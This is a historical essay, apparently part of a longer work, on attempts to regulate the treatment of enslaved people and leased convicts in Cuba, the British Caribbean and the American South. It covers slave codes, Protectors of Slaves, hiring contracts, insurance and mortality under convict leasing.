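In 1855 the crown tried to reward owners for results. It taxed slaveholders and promised part of the proceeds as prizes, including one for the large estate with the lowest death rate. Britain was pressing Spain to stop the illegal slave trade, so the crown wanted planters to rely more on births. The idea was shrewd because deaths are easier to count than meals. But with only one such prize for the whole island, most planters had little reason to change anything.

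### Tannenbaum and the sugar estates

The historian Frank Tannenbaum built a broad theory on laws like these in *Slave and Citizen* (1946). He argued that Spain and Portugal had inherited Roman laws that treated slavery as unnatural and the slave as a person. The Catholic Church also baptised slaves and performed their marriages. In his account, law and religion together made it normal to free people, so a large free Black population grew up before abolition, and former slaves became citizens more easily afterwards. English settlers had no slave law to bring with them, so planters wrote their own and defined slaves as chattels.

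By the 1970s few historians accepted this. The anthropologist Marvin Harris wrote that the crown "could publish all the laws it wanted, but in the lowlands, sugar was king." The population figures support him. Traders brought about 100,000 Africans to Cuba before 1790 and around 700,000 in the nineteenth century, but the enslaved population never reached 450,000. According to figures Tardieu cites, it grew by 3% a year between 1827 and 1841, but at most 0.6 percentage points of that came from births exceeding deaths. In the American South, where slaves had almost none of these legal rights, the enslaved population was growing by over 2% a year, nearly all of it through births.

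Cuban traders imported far more men than women, which lowered the number of births, and manumission also reduced the number of enslaved people. But the estates were deadly. Alexander von Humboldt, who visited Cuba in 1800 and 1804, reported that 15 to 18% of the slaves on some estates died every year. He heard people coolly discuss whether it paid better to spare slaves or to use them up in a few years and buy more.

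Tannenbaum was largely right that slavery was milder in Cuba if "milder" means having a chance of freedom, but wrong if it means living longer. The historian Eugene Genovese made a similar distinction between slaves' daily living conditions and their access to freedom, and a country could do well on one and terribly on the other. Free people of colour were 20% of Cuba's population in 1792 and still 15% after decades of mass slave imports, compared with about 1.4% of South Carolina's population in 1860.

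Humboldt was impressed by how many people had become free, a number he put at more than 130,000. In *acerca de la esclavitud* he writes that philanthropy does not consist in giving slaves a little more cod and a few fewer lashes. He wanted colonial governments to improve the slaves' whole position, morally as well as physically.

### Who could use the law

De la Fuente accepts part of Tannenbaum's argument but thinks Tannenbaum credited laws with a power to act that they did not have. In his account, a right in the *Partidas* meant little until a slave went to an official and claimed it, and whether slaves could do that depended on where they lived, what work they did and how much power the local planters had.

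De la Fuente's evidence is good for the towns. He has found more than five hundred petitions by slaves between 1770 and 1870 in just one section of Cuba's national archive. In a study of Cuban slave sales from 1790 to 1880, 13% of the people sold were coartados, so the custom survived the sugar boom. He also compares Louisiana under French, Spanish and American law. Free people of colour were 3.5% of the Black population there when Spain took over from France, and 12% four decades later. After the United States acquired the territory, planters there abolished or greatly restricted self-purchase. One historian attributes the rise under Spain to masters freeing their own children, but de la Fuente sensibly asks why they would have started only under Spanish rule.

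Most of the petitions sought freedom, including by coartación, or a change of owner. Few seem to concern rations or hours. A person who complained about food and won would have gone home to the same owner, who now had a grudge, so it made more sense to use a rare hearing to get away from him.

De la Fuente acknowledges that cases in which the slave got nowhere have mostly left no trace. Five hundred petitions in a century is five a year, and although other archives must hold more, Cuba had hundreds of thousands of slaves. Only about a fifth of them lived in towns in the mid-nineteenth century, nearly half of those in Havana. Many coartados never finished paying. Varella is much more pessimistic than de la Fuente about this, concluding that coartación failed as a way out of slavery because of fraud, inflated prices and owners' resistance. They may disagree less than it seems, since de la Fuente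 stresses how many people started the process and Varella how many got stuck in it.

Conditions also varied within the countryside. ACLS's *Tobacco as Freedom* describes slaves on tobacco farms who paid towards their freedom from what they grew in their own yards. *Affective Debts* (2017) examines thirty freedom suits from eastern Cuba, where there were few big plantations, and finds slaves arguing that an owner's spoken promise of freedom was a contract that compensated them for years of service. The *Anti-Slavery Reporter* explained that slaves on sugar estates could rarely claim their rights because they were too far from any official. It reported two cases of people who had freed themselves from plantations. It also warned that a new decree from Madrid, which restricted slaves to agricultural work, would take town slaves away from both officials and wages.

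Ruffin's prediction therefore failed in Havana, where owners kept making money for generations even though their slaves could sue them. Nobody tested it on the sugar estates, because the planters made sure their slaves could rarely reach a court.

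## The British reforms of 1798 to 1833: Protectors of Slaves

Britain took Trinidad from Spain in 1797 and kept its síndico. In 1824 ministers in London gave him a salary and much wider duties as Protector of Slaves, and they soon appointed Protectors in colonies that had never been Spanish. This was the most ambitious stage of amelioration, the policy of improving the treatment of enslaved people without freeing them. Planters had started the policy in the 1790s, hoping to keep Parliament from imposing measures that would be worse for them.

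### What the Leeward planters promised in 1798

By 1797 abolitionists had spent a decade trying to end the slave trade. That April Charles Ellis, a planter in the House of Commons, argued instead for treating slaves in the colonies better, so that more children would be born and survive and the trade would fade away because nobody needed it. The Commons agreed. A year later legislators from the Leeward Islands, which included Antigua, Nevis and the Virgin Islands, responded with an act of fifty-two clauses. Laws of Enslavement and Freedom in the Anglo-Atlantic World prints the act in full.

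For each slave, an owner had to provide a pound and a quarter of salt fish a week and a set amount of one staple, such as eight pounds of biscuit or twenty pounds of yams. By the same rough conversion as for the Code Noir, biscuit and fish come to about 2,200 kcal a day, and yams and fish to about 1,700. The first is roughly what Louis XIV ordered in 1685, and the second is well below it. On most of the islands, an owner could cut the ration by a fifth in any week when the estate was cutting cane or making sugar, the hardest work of the year. He could also divide the total among his slaves as he liked, though the old and the sick had to get a full share.

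The working day ran from five in the morning to seven in the evening, with two and a half hours of breaks, but the act set no limit at harvest. It regulated medical care in far more detail. It required each estate to have a hospital, a doctor who visited twice a week, and a register in which he wrote every prescription. If someone died suddenly without a recent visit from a doctor, the coroner had to hold an inquest.

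The law was meant to replace imported slaves with slaves born locally, and several clauses provided payments for births or protection during pregnancy. A woman in a settled union got four dollars for her first child and five for each later one. From the fifth month of pregnancy, her owner could give her only light work, and could confine her but not whip her.

One clever clause dealt with owners in debt. Merchants were reluctant to sell food on credit to a planter who had mortgaged everything, so his slaves went hungry. The act put debts for slaves' food and clothing ahead of all others except debts to the king, which gave merchants a reason to keep supplying a failing estate. But the slaves were the security for these debts, so a merchant could have them seized and sold to pay for their food and clothing.

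The enforcement provisions were strong. Owners had to keep weekly accounts of the food and swear once a year that they had handed it all out, and many of the fines went to whoever reported the offence. But local justices tried these cases, and slaves could not testify against white people.

The act also made it a crime to whip a slave "cruelly", without defining how many lashes were cruel. Anyone accused of murdering or maiming a slave, even his own, had to stand trial as if the victim had been free. Within thirteen years, juries had heard cases under both rules.

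### Huggins and Hodge

In 1808 John Pinney sold Mountravers, a sugar estate on Nevis, to a planter called Edward Huggins for £35,650. The price included 183 enslaved people, valued at £65 each. According to Discovering Bristol's *John Pinney*, Pinney had not wanted to deal with Huggins because of his cruelty, and people said that Huggins's slaves had tried to kill him five times. Pinney sold to him after another buyer dropped out.

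They resisted their new owner, apparently after he made them carry dung to the fields at night. His son Peter later said they went "from disobedience" to riot and then to rebellion (quoted in *The Mountravers Plantation Community*). On 23 January 1810 Huggins and two of his sons rode to the public market with a gang of them. John Burke, the island's deputy secretary, heard the whip from the street and walked up. In his deposition, reproduced by Ex-Classics, he describes Huggins standing by while two drivers flogged a man. The drivers flogged thirty-two people in all. Witnesses counted 365 lashes for one man and 291 for one woman.

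The island's assembly, itself full of planters, censured Huggins, and the authorities prosecuted him, but the jury acquitted him. Because the act set no maximum, jurors could treat even 365 lashes as severe but lawful punishment. The government in London could do little about the verdict, but it ordered the governor to dismiss the magistrates who had watched the flogging without stopping it. A second case against Huggins, in 1817, concerned two boys who got a hundred lashes each over a pair of stockings. An 1818 newspaper quoted in Bahamianology's *Slavery Across the British West Indies* reports that he was acquitted both times.

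Arthur Hodge, who owned an estate on Tortola in the Virgin Islands, had better connections than Huggins. He had studied at Oxford and sat on the islands' governing Council. In 1807 he had an enslaved man called Prosper flogged on two successive days over a mango that had fallen from a tree, and Prosper died of his injuries. No one charged Hodge for more than three years. According to *The Murder of Prosper* (Benton, 2013), witnesses at the trial in April 1811 described eight years of terror on the estate, in which more than a dozen people had died. The jury found Hodge guilty but asked for mercy. The governor refused, and Hodge became the first British slave owner in the West Indies to hang for murdering a slave.

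The number of Hodge's victims is uncertain. Executed Today repeats a claim that he had reduced his workforce from 140 people to 35, but notes that a sale notice for the estate after his death listed 160. He was charged with murdering one man, so the conviction did not depend on the total.

The Tortola jury had an easier question than the jury on Nevis, because murder had a settled meaning and the act of 1798 required the court to apply it as if Prosper had been free. The prosecution also had free witnesses, including a free Black woman who had worked for Hodge and a white man who had been his overseer. Hodge had also quarrelled with other planters, some of whom were glad to see him charged. A planter who killed people but stayed on good terms with his neighbours would probably have escaped punishment.

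### The Trinidad order of 1824

In May 1823 the abolitionist Thomas Fowell Buxton asked the Commons to free all children born to enslaved women after a certain date. George Canning, the foreign secretary, persuaded the House to vote for amelioration instead. Most of the older colonies had elected assemblies of planters, who would resist. Trinidad had none, so the king could legislate for it through an Order in Council, a decree made on the advice of his ministers. Canning presented the draft order in March 1824, and Hansard's *HC Deb 16 March 1824 vol 10 cc1064-91* prints all forty-three clauses.

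The first eight clauses set up the Protector. He could not own a plantation or any slaves who worked on one, hold a mortgage on either, or act as a planter's agent, though he could still own slaves as domestic servants. If he broke this rule, he automatically lost the post. The rule addressed the most common complaint about the Cuban síndicos. He had to attend any trial in which a slave faced death or transportation, claimed to be free, or was the victim of a violent crime. Twice a year he had to swear to a report on his work, which went to London, and the governor could not pay his salary until he had sworn to it.

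The Protector's assistants were a weak point, because the order gave that role to the commandants of the island's districts and assumed that some of them would be planters.

The rules on punishment were much more precise than those of 1798. Nobody could carry a whip in the fields, either to drive slaves or as a badge of authority. A man could get no more than twenty-five lashes in a day. The manager had to wait twenty-four hours after the offence before flogging anyone, by which time he might have calmed down. A second free person had to watch. The manager could not flog anyone who still had open wounds from an earlier flogging, which stopped him from giving a hundred lashes over four days.

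The order banned the flogging of women altogether. Managers could use the stocks or imprisonment instead, with the governor making rules against excess.

Every estate had to keep a Plantation Record Book. The manager had two days to enter any punishment of a woman and any flogging of a man that exceeded three lashes. He recorded the offence, the time and place, the number of lashes, and who ordered, carried out and witnessed the punishment. Four times a year he took a copy to the commandant and swore that it was accurate. A manager who had punished nobody had to swear to that too. The Protector copied all the returns into indexed volumes, one for each district. A manager who left out an entry faced a penalty of up to £100, and falsifying the book was a crime.

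A manager who was willing to flog someone illegally would presumably also leave the flogging out of the book, so the order added a way to check the book against the victim's body. If a slave came to court with marks of recent flogging and gave a "particular, consistent, and probable" account of an illegal punishment, the court had to convict the owner or manager unless he proved that he had not ordered the punishment or that it had been lawful. South Carolina's assembly had created a similar presumption in 1740 but let the accused swear it away, whereas in Trinidad he needed actual proof. This was the best answer any slave code had yet given to cruelty that no white person had witnessed.

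Slaves could generally testify once a clergyman had certified that they understood an oath and the Protector had entered their names in a register. But they could not testify in a civil suit that directly concerned their owner, or in a trial where a white defendant faced the death penalty. A planter was therefore at more risk from slave testimony if he flogged a slave too severely than if he killed him, because killing could be a capital crime.

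The property clauses let slaves own land, cattle and money, and sue over them as if they were free, but gave them no standing to sue over their treatment. The government promised savings banks paying 5% interest. Slaves could also buy their own freedom, or that of a spouse, child, brother or sister, whether or not the owner agreed. If owner and slave disagreed about the price, each side had an appraiser and the chief judge named an umpire. The order did not adopt the most useful part of Cuban coartación, a price fixed by the first instalment, so a slave who saved for years could find that her price had gone up.

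Illegally punishing a slave could bring a fine of £50 to £500, up to six months in prison, and loss of the slave. Anyone convicted twice lost all his slaves and could never own or manage any again. No earlier code considered here let a court bar someone from owning slaves for cruelty.

The draft set no ration or clothing allowance, and it limited working time only by banning labour between Saturday evening and Monday morning. Managers who could no longer drive people with a whip could still impose longer hours during the rest of the week.

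### How far it spread

Ministers extended the order most easily to the other colonies without elected assemblies, including Demerara and Berbice, two former Dutch colonies in what is now Guyana. Berbice got its Protector through an 1826 ordinance, which is among the texts on Laws of Enslavement and Freedom in the Anglo-Atlantic World. A new order in 1830, printed in Hansard's *Condition of the Slaves in the West*, replaced the local versions and required a Protector in every crown colony. Another order in November 1831 lowered the maximum flogging to fifteen lashes and finally set rations and working hours.

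Colonies with assemblies chose which reforms to pass. The Bahamas passed its own act in 1824, promising to protect slaves so far as this was consistent with "due order and subordination". Jamaica's assembly refused to stop the flogging of women. Protectors covered fewer than one in five enslaved people in the British Caribbean, since Jamaica alone had nearly half of them.

### Complaining in Berbice and Demerara

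Under Dutch law, enslaved people in Berbice took their grievances to the Fiscal, the public prosecutor, and the British kept the office after they took the colony in 1803. From 1826 enslaved people took their complaints to the Protector instead, although at first the same man held both posts.

To complain, a person usually had to leave the estate without permission and walk or take a boat to New Amsterdam, the main town, risking capture as a runaway. There the official questioned the complainant while a clerk wrote down the answers. The official then heard the manager and any witnesses, and sometimes sent a doctor. He could dismiss the complaint, warn or fine the manager, or start a prosecution. He could also have the complainant flogged if he decided the complaint was unfounded.

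The archives contain thousands of testimonies from a colony with little more than 20,000 enslaved people, so complaining was fairly common, which cannot be said of any French colony. It is much harder to say how often complaints succeeded. Burnard writes in his introduction to *Hearing Slaves Speak*, which presents ninety-two of these cases, that complainants more often than not left without the redress they wanted. Because the cases are a selection, their verdicts would not give a reliable success rate for the colony. There is also no firm figure for how many complainants were punished, but the historian Randy Browne, who used the same archive for *Surviving Slavery in the British Caribbean* (2017), found that complaints often backfired.

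Rosa's complaint shows the uses and limits of the procedure. In 1819 she was picking coffee on L'Espérance, an estate in Berbice, and was so far into pregnancy that she had to work on her knees. The manager was dissatisfied with how much she and the other women had picked, and ordered the driver, Zondag, to flog them. Zondag pointed out that Rosa was pregnant. By her account, the manager told him to flog her until the blood flew. Within days she went into labour and, after a difficult birth, the child was born dead, with a broken arm and an injured eye. Rosa went to the Fiscal, who took her statement, and Parliament later printed it.

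South Carolina law would have barred the use of her words against a white manager, but here an official wrote them down and members of Parliament read them. Still, the Fiscal had no way of protecting her before the Friday, and any punishment of the manager came too late to help the child. The only person there who tried to stop the flogging was Zondag, an enslaved man who would have risked being flogged himself if he refused the order.

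In *A voice for slaves*, Burnard (2018) pays particular attention to women's complaints. Many were about overwork. After the ban on flogging women, managers often punished women with solitary confinement, the stocks or less food. A woman who could not finish her task might spend the night in the stocks and start the next day weaker. The Protector could see from the record book that she had not been whipped, and might take that as a sign the law was working.

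The record books were still useful to people in London. Managers in Demerara reported about 17,000 punishments in 1829 and more than 21,000 in 1831, while the population was falling. Better record-keeping may explain some of the increase, but managers had good reason to underreport punishments, so the true numbers were probably higher. In 1833 Lord Howick, who had recently resigned as a colonial minister, cited figures like these in the Commons to argue against slavery.

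### Whether fewer people died

Deaths are a better test of the reforms than punishments, because a death is harder to hide than a flogging. In 1812 the Privy Council ordered a register of every slave in Trinidad, including births and deaths, and within a few years the other colonies had registers too. The government wanted them mainly to detect smuggled Africans, but the historian Barry Higman later used them to write *Slave Populations of the British Caribbean* (1984), which is still the standard work.

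The enslaved population fell in most of the sugar colonies. In Jamaica it went from about 346,000 in 1817 to 311,000 in 1834, and in Trinidad from nearly 26,000 in 1813 to under 21,000. Manumission accounted for some of the decline, but deaths also exceeded births, and in Jamaica the gap widened during the 1820s. Barbados was the only large sugar island where the enslaved population grew, from about 77,000 to 83,000 in roughly the same period, through births alone.

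Enslaved people survived at higher rates in Barbados, where the planter assembly resisted London, than in Trinidad, which had the strictest slave law in the empire. This suggests that Protectors and record books were not the main influence on survival.

The crop explains more. Higman found that enslaved people on sugar estates died sooner than those growing coffee or cotton, and that populations generally grew where there was no sugar, as in the Bahamas. Trinidad and Demerara were also new sugar frontiers, where planters had recently bought large numbers of Africans, most of them men, to clear land and dig canals. In Barbados, by contrast, most enslaved people in 1817 had been born on the island, and women outnumbered men.

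The end of the slave trade in 1807 pushed death rates both down and up. Newly landed Africans had died at terrible rates in their first few years, and after 1807 hardly any arrived. Owners who could not buy replacements also had more reason to keep people alive. But the Africans who had arrived as young adults before 1807 were aging by the 1820s, which raised the death rate even where treatment had not changed. Jamaica's worsening figures are therefore not proof that conditions got worse.

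The economic historian J. R. Ward is the strongest defender of amelioration on this question. According to Burnard and Candlin's 2018 article, *Sir John Gladstone and the Debate over the Amelioration of Slavery*, he judges it largely a success on its own terms. He argues that food, health and output per slave improved significantly from the 1780s, although punishment remained frequent. But much of this improvement came before 1824 and in places without a Protector, so it is better evidence for the effect of planters' self-interest than for the effect of regulation. Browne's evidence from Berbice is consistent with this. He finds that the reforms changed some punishments but did not noticeably improve people's chances of survival.

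The law set no rations or weekday hours until the end of 1831, so it could hardly have done much to reduce deaths from hunger and exhaustion. The Trinidad order dealt mainly with whipping, which horrified the British public, but digging cane holes and working night shifts in the boiling house probably killed more people than whipping did.

### Whether it delayed abolition

Sir John Gladstone, the father of the future prime minister, supported amelioration because he wanted slavery to last. He was a Liverpool merchant who owned estates in Demerara but did not live there, and he favoured less whipping, better housing and Christian teaching. Burnard and Candlin argue that he had a real chance of success in the 1820s, because Tory ministers trusted his judgement and preferred gradual change to an experiment with freedom.

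The record of his own estates gave the idea little support. In August 1823 they were at the centre of a large revolt in Demerara, led by an enslaved man called Jack Gladstone. A rumour had spread that the king had granted the slaves freedom and that the planters were hiding it. The estates' manager had resisted the owner's reforms, and slaves under the new system complained mainly that they worked harder and for longer. The government responded with a royal proclamation, printed in Hansard directly after the Trinidad order, that slaves would be "undeserving of our protection" unless they submitted entirely to their masters.

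Spence (2014) argues in *Ameliorating Empire* that planters led the policy until 1823 in order to preserve slavery, and that abolitionists then took it up because they expected regulation to end slavery gradually. The historian Christa Dierksheide puts more weight on the planters' obstruction. She argues that abolition would have been harder to achieve if more planters had behaved like Gladstone, but that they refused the mild reforms and so drove the government to stronger ones.

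*Improper and Almost Rebellious Conduct*, an article in the *American Historical Review*, gives enslaved people a larger part in this history. Once they had rights to food, bodily protection and family life, they defended those rights before magistrates, increasingly in groups and in public. Their claims strengthened the idea that they were the king's subjects and not merely property. The case files also went to London and were hard to reconcile with the planters' assurances.

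Amelioration plainly postponed freedom in 1823. Buxton's proposal would have freed every child born after a fixed date, but the Commons chose Canning's reforms instead, and children were born into slavery for another ten years. It is harder to prove that the policy's failure then hastened abolition, because so much else happened at the same time. Tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica rose at Christmas 1831, and the West Indian interest lost many of its seats when Britain reformed its electoral system in 1832. Still, ministers had already tried regulation for eight years when the Jamaican revolt began. The assemblies' refusals and the punishment returns made it difficult to justify another round of regulation by arguing that planters needed only a little more time.

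Parliament voted to abolish slavery in August 1833 and gave the owners £20 million in compensation. From the following August, most of the people it freed still had to work for their former owners as "apprentices" for terms of up to six years, though the system collapsed in 1838. Section 11 of the *Slavery Abolition Act, 1833* (Irish Statute Book) required employers to give these apprentices the same food, clothing, lodging and medical care that slaves had been due under local law. Parliament thus kept the slave codes' minimum welfare standards for people who were no longer property, and sent magistrates from Britain to enforce them.

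## Leased workers: slave hiring and convict leasing

The act of 1833 left Caribbean planters in charge of workers they no longer owned and would lose within six years, so they had little reason to care whether a worker would still be healthy in ten years. The American South had two longer-lasting versions of this arrangement. Owners rented out slaves by the year before the Civil War, and states and counties rented out prisoners after it.

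### Hiring by the year

In Virginia a hiring contract usually ran from the beginning of January to Christmas. According to the Document Bank of Virginia, the hirer had to provide food, housing and clothing and look after the person's health, and hiring was common enough for printers to sell blank forms. Encyclopedia Virginia's *Slave Insurance* reports that by the eve of the Civil War, hirers employed between half and two thirds of the enslaved male labourers in cities such as Richmond and Lynchburg.

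Some contracts specified clothes. One for the hire of a man called Emory in 1815 promised two linen shirts, two pairs of linen trousers, a wool suit, stockings, double-soled shoes and a wool hat. Chesapeake Heartland's *Unfree Labor*, which describes the contract, adds that after a year's hard labour such clothes might be little more than rags. Other contracts left upkeep to custom. In 1818 the college that became the University of Virginia hired four men, two boys and a woman for $670. Monticello's *Central College Contract for Hire of Slave Laborers* gives the price and the date for returning them, but no terms on food, clothing or doctors.

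It made sense to specify clothing in a hiring contract, because an owner could see whether a hired-out slave came home at Christmas with shoes, but nobody could check then what he had eaten months earlier.

An owner could sue a hirer who injured a slave through neglect or put him to work the contract did not allow. Courts disagreed about accidents caused by a fellow worker. In *Scudder v. Woodbridge* (1846), Georgia's Supreme Court held that an owner could sue over the death of a slave hired to a steamboat. A free worker usually had no such claim, because courts assumed he had accepted the risk of careless colleagues, but the Georgia judges reasoned that a slave could not report such colleagues or walk off the boat. North Carolina's Supreme Court refused a similar claim against a railroad in 1858 and left owners to protect themselves by contract. In either state, any damages would have gone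 to the owner, not to the dead man's family.

Owners could also buy life insurance on their slaves. Baltimore Life, the largest such insurer in Virginia, charged $2 a year for every $100 of cover on a twenty-five-year-old slave, double its rate for a white person of that age. By the late 1830s it charged $3 more for a slave who worked in a Richmond coal mine. Over a third of the policies its new Richmond office sold in 1854 covered people hired out to railroads.

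The company never covered more than two thirds of a slave's value and banned second policies on the same person. In 1839 it told an agent that it wanted to "leave no room for fraud". An owner with full cover would have lost nothing if the slave died, and one with more than full cover would have made a profit.

### Slaves with two masters

*Divided Mastery* (2004), by the historian Jonathan Martin, gives the fullest account of how hiring affected relations between the owner, the hirer and the enslaved person. A sale transferred all of the owner's rights at once, but hiring split them into "separate spheres with awkward temporal boundaries" (Martin, quoted in ProQuest's *Slave Hiring & the Dynamics of American Slavery*). Owners and hirers argued over where those boundaries lay.

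Martin finds that enslaved people used hiring to shape their work and family lives and to bring owners and hirers into conflict. A man whose hirer underfed him could go back and tell his owner, who stood to lose valuable property and could sue. This was a much weaker protection than going to a Cuban síndico, because the owner decided whether to act. He might have to refund some of the rent if he took the man home, and he might prefer to believe the hirer.

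A few enslaved people hired out their own time. They found work for themselves and paid the owner part, usually most, of what they earned, according to UNCG Libraries. North Carolina banned the practice in 1794 but generally did not enforce the law.

Hiring did not make treatment worse for everyone. John Zaborney's *Slaves for Hire* finds that hired people in Virginia experienced everything from nearly full autonomy to harsh exploitation, depending on the job, the place, and the beliefs and finances of both owner and hirer. The hirer's legal power could still be frightening. John Mann, the defendant in *State v. Mann*, had hired Lydia, the enslaved woman he shot.

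### What care is worth to the person in control

The financial side of this comes down to one comparison. Call whoever controls the worker the holder. It pays the holder to provide some piece of care when

*c* < *d* × *L*

Here *c* is the cost of the care, including any work lost to rest, *d* is the fall in the risk of losing the worker over the same period, and *L* is what that loss would cost the holder. None of these terms includes the worker's own loss.

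Suppose that good shoes, more meat and a doctor cost $20 a year and halve a man's yearly chance of dying, from 6% to 3%. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Holder | Loss if he dies (*L*) | Value of the care (*d* × *L*) | Worth $20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner who would pay $1,000 for a replacement | $1,000 | $30 | Yes |
| The same owner, insured for two thirds | $333 | $10 | No |
| Owner who would pay $300 for a replacement | $300 | $9 | No |
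| Hirer who must repay the owner in full | $1,000 | $30 | Yes |
| Hirer liable for nothing | $0 | $0 | No |

The care and its benefit to the man are the same in every row. An owner provides the care only if he stands to lose more than about $667.

Real hirers usually had a little to lose. In 1854 a Richmond shoemaker wrote that his assistant Edward would sell for $1,100 or $1,200, and that good bootmakers hired for $200 a year. If a hired bootmaker died in June and the hirer still owed the full year's rent, the hirer lost about $100, less than a tenth of the owner's loss.

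Insurance protected the owner's money, which weakened his reason to spend any of it on the slave. Some of the incentive to keep the slave alive passed to the insurer, which would not provide necessities such as shoes but did try to limit its risk. Several companies cancelled a policy if the slave changed jobs without their written consent, and most policies lasted only a few years so that the company could reassess the person's health.

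### How states leased their prisoners

The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865 except as punishment for crime. According to 64 Parishes, every Southern state but Virginia was leasing convicts by 1867, and Virginia later leased some to railroads. In *The Convict Lease System in the Southern States* (1885), the novelist George Washington Cable collected what the states had published about the results. He distinguished leasing from the contract system used elsewhere, in which a business bought prisoners' labour for certain hours inside a prison that officials still ran. A lessee took the prisoners away and often ran their custody, discipline and medical care too.

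The terms of convict leases varied by state. Georgia signed a twenty-year lease. Tennessee asked at least $100,000 a year for its penitentiary and everyone in it. Mississippi let lessees sub-lease prisoners to planters and railroad contractors, so the man who whipped a prisoner might have no contract with the state. Alabama priced prisoners by strength. The journalist Douglas Blackmon found in *Hard Time* (2001) that in 1897 the state charged a coal company $18.50 a month for a "first class" man and $9 for a "dead hand", one of the weakest.

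Alabama's counties made their own leases of people convicted of petty offences, who served longer terms to work off their court costs. In April 1903 a court convicted John Clarke, a Black miner, of gambling. He could not pay what he owed, so he had to work ten days for the fine and another 104 for the fees of the sheriff, the clerk and the witnesses. Jefferson County leased him to a mine for $9 a month. Falling rock killed him a month and three days later.

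The sheriffs lived largely off these fees, so they had a reason to arrest people, and as long as they kept doing so, a lessee who lost a prisoner could expect another. *One Dies, Get Another* (Mancini 1996), the standard history of leasing, takes its title from a Southern delegate's remark to a national conference on charities in 1883. The delegate said that before the war an owner could afford to get a doctor for a good slave, or even fill his teeth with gold, but nobody owned the convicts, so if one died, you got another.

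### Welfare terms and inspectors

The leases and prison rules contained some protections, mostly weak ones. Georgia told its lessees to remove a prisoner's shackles promptly if he was severely ill, and to let prisoners off the chain on Sundays. In Texas a sergeant needed an order from the prison board before whipping anyone, though the superintendent reported in 1880 that many sergeants on farms had not obtained one. Alabama required companies to bury prisoners "decently" if no relative claimed the body.

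States were more careful about escapes. An Alabama company owed $150 for each prisoner who escaped, and its guards were allowed to shoot anyone who tried, which could spare the company the fine. Lessees in South Carolina owed the state about $25,000 in such penalties by 1881. These fines made the lessee's *L* large for an escape but left it near zero for a death.

Inspection was often useless. In 1880 Alabama's inspectors reported that convicts were well fed and "kindly and humanely treated". Two years later a new warden found filthy prisons and men who he believed had not washed their faces in twelve months. The men were too frightened to tell him how the lessees had treated them. Louisiana published almost nothing about its convicts between 1873 and 1889. When Cable asked for a report on the Arkansas penitentiary, the lessee, Zeb Ward, replied that its business was "of a private nature".

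State governments also profited from the leases they were supposed to police, though how much is uncertain. The economist Garland Brinkley (1999), reviewing Mancini's book, says convict leasing supplied 10% of Alabama's revenue in 1883 and 73% in 1898. But the Alabama Department of Archives & History's *Alabama Convict Labor Revenue and Demographics, 1896* (2021), which relies on the state treasurer's reports, puts the share at 2 to 7% between the 1870s and 1895. That contradicts Brinkley's first figure and makes the second hard to believe. Smaller sums could still matter. In Arkansas, lessees began paying the state in 1883, and the income made leasing particularly difficult to end, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Convict Lease System*. North Carolina's warden was pleased to report that his convicts had earned $678.78 more than the prison department cost over two years, during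 which 178 of the men it had sent to build railroads died.

### How many died

The last two rows below use counts from the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Convict-Lease System*. The other rows come from official figures that Cable collected.

| State and period | Prisoners | Deaths per 100 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 1881 | Inside the prison | 1.5 |
| Virginia, 1881 | On a railroad | 8.5, or 11 with accidents |
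| North Carolina, 1879–80 | On railroads | 11.5 |
| Texas, 1879–80 | On railroads | 4.7 |
| Texas, 1879–80 | On plantations | 4.9 |
| Texas, 1879–80 | In wood-cutting camps | Over 25 |
| Mississippi, 1880–81 | In outside gangs | Over 8 |
| Louisiana, 1881 | All convicts | 14 |
| Alabama, 1894–96 | State prisoners in mines | About 7 |
| Alabama, 1894–96 | County prisoners in mines | About 12 |

Virginia offers the best comparison because both figures are for the same state and year. Even excluding accidental deaths, convicts on the railroad died at more than five times the rate of those in the prison. States generally claimed to send out only fit convicts, so the men on the railroad should, if anything, have been healthier to begin with.

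Some of these death rates are probably too low, since lessees could return men who were no longer useful. North Carolina's railroads returned twenty-one men who then died in the penitentiary, and Cable counted them among the railroad deaths. According to the Equal Justice Initiative (2020), a Mississippi grand jury found that of 204 prisoners leased in January 1887, twenty were dead by June and twenty-three more were back in the penitentiary. Alabama's companies often sent sick and dying prisoners home.

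Cable exaggerated when he claimed that hardly anyone survived ten years of leasing. His evidence was that of 117 Mississippi prisoners with sentences of ten years or more, none had served eleven. But seventy-seven of them had ten-year sentences and would have been free by then. At a death rate of 8 to 10% a year, around 35 to 43% of prisoners would survive a decade, so escapes, pardons and the system's short history must explain much of the shortage of long-serving prisoners.

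The Alabama rows suggest that good inspection helped. From 1885 the state's chief inspector, Reginald Dawson, visited the prisons regularly and reduced workloads and punishments. He also gave each state prisoner a card with his release date, so that he could complain if the company kept him too long. The slave codes had left such records with managers and officials. County prisoners got much less protection and died at nearly twice the rate. Inspection may not explain the whole gap, because county prisoners also served shorter terms, which gave a company less reason to keep them fit. Even under Dawson, about 7% of the state prisoners in the mines died each year, though the encyclopedia gives 4 to 5% for state prisoners generally.

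### Worse than slavery?

In 1888 a committee of the Mississippi legislature investigated the leases and called them a servitude worse than slavery, because it was "without any of the safeguards resulting from the ownership of the slave". Frank Johnson quotes the report in *Convict-Lease System in the Southern States* (1903) and says that about 10% of the state's convicts usually died each year, and 17% in the worst year.

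White Mississippians had reasons to like this comparison, since it implied that slavery had been fairly safe for the slaves. On deaths, though, they were probably right. Baltimore Life charged $5 per $100 of coverage for an enslaved coal miner, so it would have lost money if many more than five in a hundred had died each year. For railroad work, insurers charged roughly $2.50 to $4 in total. Among convicts, about 7 to 12 in a hundred died each year in Alabama's mines, and 8 to 11 on the North Carolina and Virginia railroads. The premiums were partly guesswork, and Baltimore Life stopped insuring coal miners for a while after a run of accidents, so $5 may have been too low. Insurers also chose healthy people, whereas many convicts arrived sick from county jails. These problems could narrow the gap between the death rates of slaves and convicts but are unlikely to close it.

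The comparison is less clear on everything except survival. A convict who survived his sentence went free, and his children were not born convicts. Convicts in Alabama could earn cash for coal they dug beyond their daily quota.

The formula also predicts that owning people will not protect them when replacements are cheap, and Hanson's survey on Overcoming Bias supports this. He writes that through most of history, war captives replenished slave populations and high interest rates made raising children a poor investment, so owners often worked people to death. He thinks distant ownership made this worse, because managers' rewards depended on immediate production. His account fits what Humboldt heard in Cuba, where planters debated working people until they were used up while slave ships were still arriving. Hanson argues that the American South was different because interest rates were low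 and the ban on slave imports gave owners a strong motive to preserve their workforce.

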